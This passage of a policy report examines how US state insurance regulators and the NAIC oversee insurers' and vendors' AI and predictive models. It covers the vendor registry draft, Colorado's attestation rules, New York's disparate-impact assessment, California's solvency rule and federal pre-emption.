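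### Promises a vendor can't keep

Lapham told the innovation committee on 14 August that the July draft had drawn 11 comment letters with five main themes. The first theme, objections to the yearly attestation, is the most persuasive. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which sells property analytics to insurers, supported most of the draft, including the single registry and direct filing. But he said no officer of a vendor could attest that its products comply with the law in every state, because the vendor doesn't control which rating plan a score goes into or where an insurer deploys it. Panesso made the same point and added that different statutes may apply to different uses of a product.

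Chou replied that regulators lack the large staffs that vendors and insurers have, so regulators want vendors to take responsibility for what they develop and sign for it. Rehor accepted that vendors should attest to something, and suggested that they could vouch for the product as they license it to the insurer. Chou agreed that insurers have their own responsibility.

This exchange comes close to a solution. The roof vendor could attest that its documentation is accurate, that it tested the current version, and that the score is suitable for the uses it lists. The insurer would be responsible for any other use and for the prices it charges. Panesso's alternative, in which the vendor would attest only that it had reviewed its products in conjunction with applicable laws, is too weak because a vendor could truthfully sign that after a review that found serious problems.

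### Trade secrets and open records

The second theme was confidentiality. The NAIC would treat what vendors submit as confidential, and it isn't subject to open records laws, which let the public request government documents. State insurance departments are subject to those laws, so the NAIC would share information that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that have the legal authority to keep it secret. The drafters acknowledge that some states may need new statutes for this.

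Rehor wanted a vendor's filing duties to apply only in states that protect vendors as strongly as they protect insurers. This would give legislatures a reason to adopt those protections, but until they did, regulators in states without them would get less information about models that already affect their residents. Abbott welcomed the stronger protections in the July draft and asked for more, including for insurers' sensitive information. There is no record of anyone raising the security of the registry, despite the cybersecurity incident at the NAIC, which Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026) dates to June.

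Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council, which represents insurance technology companies, objected that a public registry would reveal which vendors an insurer uses. McKenney and Stolyarov replied that this information is already public in rating and underwriting, and that only the proprietary part of a model is confidential. The draft may not propose a public registry, since it gives access to regulators and doesn't mention the public.

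Carlton Fields reports that Nevada's regulators would keep a model's mathematics, weights and methods confidential, but let consumers learn that an insurer used a vendor's model on them and what data about them went into it. This is sensible because consumers can spot errors in their data, such as a photo of someone else's roof, without knowing the model's formula.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

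Abbott doubted that registration would really be voluntary. APCIA doesn't want insurers to lose valuable tools because a vendor declines to register or to disclose proprietary information. Harrison found it unclear what a vendor would gain by registering. Eversman had asked in July what would encourage vendors to register, and why regulators didn't make registration compulsory if it helped both them and insurers. Lapham expected the incentive to come from insurers that prefer registered vendors.

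McKenney gave the main reason for a voluntary registry, which is that the alternatives seemed to require legislation that might differ from state to state. Regulators can set up a voluntary registry together without waiting for legislation. A voluntary registry also answers ACLI's earlier complaint about authority, at least for registration. The power to ban a product still has to come from each state's law on insurers.

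The draft makes registration voluntary but still requires the information. Abbott's objection is therefore mostly to the ban, on which regulators have the better argument. Regulators can't tell whether prices are lawful without finding out how the model sets them, and the vendor's wish for secrecy doesn't change that. In the case of the unadopted bulletin, regulators got their information without a registry.

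But a ban would hurt insurers and their customers as well as the vendor. If 30 home insurers priced their policies with the roof score, a sudden ban would leave all of them without a current price list. So regulators would find it hardest to ban the products that the most insurers depend on. Rehor asked for a materiality threshold, written notice and time for the vendor to fix the problem. Abbott asked for transition periods and rules on older models already in use. A notice period would also give insurers time to find another supplier, so regulators could more credibly threaten a ban.

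### When a change is material

Commenters also wanted an objective definition of a material change, which the draft lacks. Regulators may ask for documents if a change appears to significantly alter a model's behaviour, risk or effect on consumers, but the vendor must first decide whether to report it. Lapham said vendors should report "in a timely manner", but the draft sets no deadline.

The choice of measure would strongly affect which changes vendors report. Suppose the roof vendor retrains its model and rescores 50,000 homes. The average score stays at 4, but 4,000 homes move into a worse price tier and 4,000 into a better one, each by $150 a year. A vendor that looked only at the average would report nothing, although 4,000 households would pay a total of $600,000 more a year. If a rule required a report whenever more than, say, 2 percent of customers changed tier, the vendor would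 have to report this change, because 16 percent did.

But the vendor may not know where an insurer draws the lines between its tiers, so regulators would need a measure based on the scores, such as the share of homes whose score changed by two points or more. They could also require a report whenever the vendor adds a data source or retrains the model. That would be easier to check, but regulators would receive many notices about harmless updates.

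### The patchwork the states already have

Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC argued in August that the framework duplicates insurers' existing duties and states' filing rules. She also asked the group to coordinate with other NAIC groups, particularly the one modernising market conduct regulation. According to NAMIC, that group has also considered third-party oversight and planned to have recommendations ready for the Fall National Meeting. Two NAIC groups could therefore have proposed different rules for the same vendors at that meeting.

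Klarkowski said NAMIC's members hadn't reported trouble getting information from vendors, which seems to conflict with McKenney's account. Both could be right if insurers are satisfied with less detail than a regulator needs. Klarkowski agreed that vendors and insurance departments need a way to communicate, since the vendor's only formal relationship is with the insurer.

Doug Ommen of Iowa said that, without a common framework, vendors there register as advisory organisations, a category meant for bodies that pool insurers' loss data and use it to develop rates. He said vendors don't really fit that category, so Iowa has to revoke or deny their registration, ask them to withdraw, or find an alternative. Klarkowski said Arizona has created a category for data and model vendors, while other states let unlicensed companies submit models for informational purposes through the system insurers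 use to file rates. She wanted regulators to start by finding out which of these approaches work.

That would be a useful exercise, but her examples also support creating a registry, because a vendor selling in all three kinds of state has to follow three procedures. Chou asked NAMIC for a specific list of duplications. Mary Block of Vermont said the project had begun because insurers and vendors complained about the lack of a uniform framework, and she didn't want to reopen that debate.

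The July draft would resolve only part of this. The registry would show how each state classifies a vendor, for instance as an advisory organisation in one and a data and model vendor in another, but the states would keep their own categories. The July draft also uses the term "licensee" without defining it. Panesso asked regulators to restore the December draft's definition, which included advisory organisations. Restoring it would clarify who is covered, but it could also exempt vendors, including ISO, a longtime advisory organisation, in states that license them as advisory organisations.

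States also disagree on where underwriting ends. The draft treats placing a customer in a price tier as underwriting, while David Dahl of Oregon said it is usually pricing. Stolyarov said Nevada counts it as rating even when the placement determines which company in a group insures the customer. The roof vendor would be covered in both states but might have to follow different filing rules in each.

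Lapham said that finishing in time for the Fall National Meeting would depend on the work over the following three or four months. The NAIC's web page for the group, *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026), lists an hour-long session at that meeting on 16 November. It is unclear whether the group had a revised draft by then or voted on one.

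## What states can do with the answers

Version 5.0 of the Supplement has no score, pass mark or penalty. The NAIC says only that the answers should affect how regulators plan an examination and how much further work they do. To fine an insurer or make it change a model, a regulator generally has to show that the company broke a state insurance law. Those laws apply to an insurer's decisions, whatever software it used in making them. Houdek, who chairs the working group, reminded Wisconsin insurers of this in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, 2025).

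### From a troubling answer to an order

The fraud model that the imaginary car insurer bought sent 10 percent of honest claims from group B to a six-week investigation, but only 5 percent of those from group A. An examiner would first ask the company to explain the gap. If the explanation was poor, the examiner could widen the review from a sample of claims to every claim the model had scored in the past year.

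Many state examination statutes follow an NAIC model law that sets out the next steps. The examiners write a report, and the company has up to 30 days to respond. The commissioner then adopts the report, sends the examiners back for more work or calls a hearing. If the report shows that the company broke the law, the commissioner can order it to correct the violation.

An inquiry can also end in an informal agreement or a voluntary compliance plan. Exhibit C's question about past regulatory action lists both among the possible outcomes, along with outside monitoring, restitution, fines and orders to stop a practice. In a compliance plan, the car insurer might agree to have the vendor retrain the model without ZIP codes, test the new version on a random sample of claims and send the regulator the error rates every quarter. These steps would probably help customers more than a fine would.

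The regulator's legal case depends on what the AI model does. For a model that handles claims, the obvious choice is the state's law on unfair claims practices. The NAIC's model act on these practices forbids insurers to delay paying claims they clearly owe, but only if the violations are flagrant or frequent enough to indicate a general business practice. One careless adjuster's mistakes might not meet that test, but an AI model applies the same rule to every claim, so a regulator who finds one bad result can often find hundreds more like it. Fines under the NAIC act are small, at up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $100,000 in total, although states set their own amounts.

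The racial gap itself would be harder to act on. In property and casualty insurance, the NAIC's model law on unfair trade practices mainly treats discrimination as refusing or limiting coverage, and rating laws cover prices. Unequal fraud investigations aren't clearly covered by either. A regulator could therefore have a good case about the delays but a weak one about the discrimination that prompted the inquiry.

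A pricing model is easier to deal with because the regulator can disapprove the rates and, in many states, order refunds. If a faulty model left an insurer short of reserves, financial regulators could use their powers over companies in hazardous condition. In many states, those powers include ordering a company to correct weaknesses in its governance.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often regulators have acted over an insurer's AI. Informal agreements may never become public, and an order about late payments might not mention that a model chose which claims to delay. The material the NAIC published on the pilot through August 2026 reports no penalty or examination finding based on a company's answers.

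### Questions that some states have turned into duties

Three states have gone further than the Supplement or acted separately. Colorado has a binding regulation on insurers' models, New York has issued detailed guidance, and California has adopted a solvency rule that covers AI among other long-term risks.

| Subject | What the Supplement asks | What a state requires or expects |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of models in the areas the regulator chooses | Colorado: an up-to-date inventory with version control and reasons for material changes |
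| Board | What part the board plays | Colorado: oversight by the board or one of its committees |
| Human involvement | Whether a human is in the loop | Colorado: a health care provider is ultimately responsible when a model informs a decision to refuse or change treatment |
| Customers | How the company promotes awareness of its AI | Colorado: enough information for a customer to act on an adverse decision |
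| Discrimination | How the company tests its models | New York: a documented three-step assessment |
| Accountability | No signed statement | Colorado: a yearly attestation by an officer |
| Financial risk | Whether the company's risk assessments cover AI | California: an analysis of long-term risks, including technological ones |

### Colorado's signature and its missing test

Colorado's rules rest on a statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). It forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics in any insurance practice. The ban includes discrimination through outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models, under rules the commissioner adopts. Because the statute covers claims as well as coverage and prices, Colorado would have a better case than most states against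 the hypothetical fraud model.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets the governance rules. They have applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the Division extended them to private car and health insurers in October 2025. They cover those insurers that use outside consumer data, such as credit scores, locations or shopping habits, or models that rely on it.

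Whether the regulation covers a model therefore depends more on the data it uses than on its technology. The fraud model would be covered because it uses ZIP codes and insurance scores. A GLM that uses credit scores is also covered, so insurers in Colorado gain little by arguing that GLMs aren't AI. A neural network that estimated repair costs only from customers' photos probably wouldn't be covered.

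Each year the insurer sends the Division a report of up to ten pages, and an officer attests that the company complies with the regulation. A company that can't attest to compliance must submit a corrective action plan. Insurers that use no outside consumer data must sign a statement saying so. An insurer that overlooks a model when completing Exhibit A may just appear to make little use of AI, but in Colorado the same oversight may mean that an officer has signed an untrue statement. Penalties for violations range from fines to loss of the company's licence.

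The regulation is much weaker on testing. Insurers are supposed to describe the statistical tests for unfair discrimination that the Colorado Division of Insurance requires, but the Division has not yet said what those tests are. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing tests in their reports for 2024 and 2025, but not in later reports. The Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the new version covers all three lines of insurance and has no end date, so the waiver lasts until the Division adopts testing rules.

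Car and health insurers could therefore omit any description of tests from their first full reports, which were due on 1 July. Five years after the statute passed, Colorado could penalise an insurer for lacking a governance framework but had no standard test of whether a framework prevents discrimination. The regulation also directs insurers to look for discrimination by race, although the statute protects many other groups.

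The Division can still investigate a particular model, because the waiver doesn't suspend the statute. But the first consequence may well be that the insurer fixes the model. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) requires the commissioner's rules to give insurers a reasonable time to remedy a model with an unfairly discriminatory impact.

### New York's search for a fairer alternative

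New York has described a test, though in a weaker kind of document, Circular Letter No. 7, which its Department of Financial Services issued on 11 July 2024. The letter applies to every insurer authorised in the state, health maintenance organisations and the state's insurance fund, and does not follow the Model Bulletin, according to Locke Lord. It was still on the NAIC's list of state AI rules and guidance in May 2026.

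The letter's three steps resemble the way US courts analyse disparate impact:

1. The insurer checks whether its use of AI or outside data has a disproportionate adverse effect on similar customers from a protected group.
2. If so, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect.
3. If it finds one, it searches for another variable or method that would meet the same business need with less effect on the group.

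Suppose the imaginary car insurer finds that its territory multipliers cost drivers in group B $80 a year more than similar drivers in group A. It can justify this at the second step because drivers in the territories with higher multipliers have more accidents. At the third step, it finds that using annual mileage instead would predict accidents almost as well and reduce the gap to $30. The letter would then lead the insurer to change its model. None of Exhibit C's 15 requests asks for alternatives, so the same insurer could answer an examiner truthfully by reporting only the $80 gap and the accident figures.

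Alston & Bird (2024) call the assessment mandatory, while Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence and External Data* (2024) describes the letter as guidance that signals the department's enforcement priorities. The second description is more precise, because the department would have to rely on the statutes the letter interprets to penalise a company that skipped the assessment. In practice the difference may be small, because a company with no assessment would have little evidence to offer if the department accused it of discrimination.

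The letter covers only underwriting and pricing. The fraud model, which affects claims, would escape it.

### California looks further ahead

California's new Long-Term Solvency Planning Regulation is about insurers' finances. Commissioner Ricardo Lara completed it in the autumn of 2026, with extra requirements for companies that write more than $50 million a year in premiums nationwide, Insurance Journal reported. The California Department of Insurance's press release on the proposal, *‘Resilience is a global responsibility’* (2026), says companies would document risks and opportunities projected for 2030, 2040 and 2050.

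AI is a small part of the California Department of Insurance's solvency planning rule. The October 2025 draft, *Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025), did not mention AI by name, although it covered large datasets, data quality, cyber security and new technologies. Most of its detail was about climate. The department has since presented AI as one of the risks the rule addresses.

The rule would give a financial examiner more information than Exhibit B does. Under the Supplement, an insurer can say that its enterprise risk management considers AI and cite a page. The California draft required larger insurers to record which emerging risks they considered material, how they had analysed those risks and what they were doing about them. But a projection for 2050 won't reveal much about AI, because the technology changes so much in a single year. An insurer could also pass every solvency test while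 its fraud model delayed honest customers' claims.

California's AI survey may lead to rules about how insurers treat customers. The state is holding a public workshop on 15 December about human oversight, insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology and other subjects, according to Insurance Journal. Insurers have until the end of December to answer the survey, so any decision on new safeguards will probably fall to Lara's successor, Jane Kim, whom Insurance Journal's *People Moves* (2026) identifies as commissioner-elect.

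Other states may add their own duties. Rodriguez reported a Connecticut proposal that would require companies to be able to halt unauthorised AI actions. This goes beyond the Supplement's question about how a company assesses reversibility.

### Whether Washington could override the states

President Trump issued an executive order against state AI rules in December 2025. According to *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026), the order called for a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic rules, and threatened to restrict broadband money and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers, which could describe most insurance law. By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no sign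 of suing a state or withholding money under the order.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to win in court. That would be unusually hard with insurance laws, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields state laws that regulate the business of insurance from general federal statutes. The Supreme Court also held in *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946) that the Act frees state insurance regulation from the limits of the Constitution's commerce clause. The federal government would therefore lose one of the usual arguments against state laws that burden companies operating nationwide. It could still bring other constitutional claims, and the Act probably wouldn't stop it from attaching conditions to grants.

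The Supplement is safer from legal challenge than Colorado's regulation because it relies on general examination powers that aren't specific to AI. The vendor framework is more vulnerable because a company that sells roof scores doesn't insure anyone, so it could argue that a law aimed at vendors doesn't regulate the business of insurance. States would reply that the scores help set insurance prices.

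Congress could remove the protection by passing a law that names insurance. The main pre-emption proposal of mid-2026 was a House discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, explain that it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years, but not state laws on what happens after a model's launch or laws that apply to everyone.

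Most insurance rules would have survived that test. An insurer that breaks a claims law by using a model does so after the model's launch, and the law also applies to companies that don't use AI. The draft might have affected Colorado's requirement for written policies on how insurers design and develop models, since an insurer that builds its own pricing model is also a developer. Even so, McCarran-Ferguson would have given Colorado a defence unless the final text mentioned insurance.

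The draft had not become law by early December 2026. By then, Trahan had put forward a revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### The argument for one national rule

Trump argues that many separate state rules would hold the United States back in its race with China. His argument concerns the companies that develop the most powerful models and has little to do with how a car insurer prices its policies. Insurers have a more practical reason to want a single rule. The imaginary car insurer would have to file a signed report in Colorado, assess its pricing models by New York's method and answer California's survey if it sold policies in all three states.

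But a federal AI rule would remove only part of that work. The insurer would still have to follow about fifty sets of claims and rating laws, which determine whether a model's decisions are legal. Making insurers' duties fully uniform would mean replacing state insurance regulation, a much bigger step than pre-empting AI rules.

State regulators, who opposed federal limits in 2025, prefer to work through the NAIC, using common bulletins, questionnaires and perhaps a model law to make their rules more consistent. This keeps decisions with officials who know insurance, but it is a slow way to make rules uniform. The Supplement lets every regulator change the questions, and Colorado and New York wrote their own rules without waiting for common ones.

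### Who will judge the answers

Regulators doubt they have enough resources. Lara said in 2025 that technology was advancing faster than "our departmental resources" (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). He was promoting his solvency regulation at the time, so he had a reason to stress the problem. But California is the country's largest insurance market, and departments in small states are unlikely to have more specialists. Romero of the NAIC's staff and Chou of Connecticut have also said regulators are short of people.

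A department could have trouble just reading the responses. If it sent Exhibit C to 20 insurers and asked each about ten models, it would receive 3,000 answers. Colorado's ten-page limit keeps its reports manageable, but a company has to cover 13 subjects in that space, so the Division would need to request the underlying documents to check any subject properly.

Regulators also need different skills to judge different answers. Financial examiners already assess whether a board receives useful reports and whether auditors are independent, so they can probably handle most of Exhibit B after some training. They are less likely to know whether an insurer chose the right fairness measure or whether its method of inferring race hid a difference between groups. Judging that takes a statistician, preferably one who knows insurance. The pilot states received training in data science, but it is easier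 to teach an examiner to recognise a weak answer than to rerun the analysis.

Colorado's case suggests that even a committed department can struggle with this part. The state has a statute, a regulation and a commissioner who wants stronger rules, but by June 2026 it hadn't adopted a test for car, health or life insurers. The delay may also reflect disagreement over what the test should measure, so it doesn't prove that the department lacks staff.

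States can get help by pooling their work or hiring outside experts. Sixteen states pooled their work on a health insurance survey, which concentrated on insurers with more than $250 million in premiums (NAIC, 2025). One group of specialists could also review a model that insurers use in many states. Regulators can hire outside experts for an examination, and most state laws make the insurer pay for them, so a department with no data scientist could still have someone test the imaginary fraud model.

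The consultancies that know the most about insurers' AI also sell advice to insurers, so a regulator hiring one as an outside expert would have to check for conflicts of interest. A state can usually charge the insurer for an expert's work during a formal examination. But if it sent the questions as a separate inquiry, or used them in desk analysis, it might have to pay for the expert itself or rely on its own staff to spot problems.
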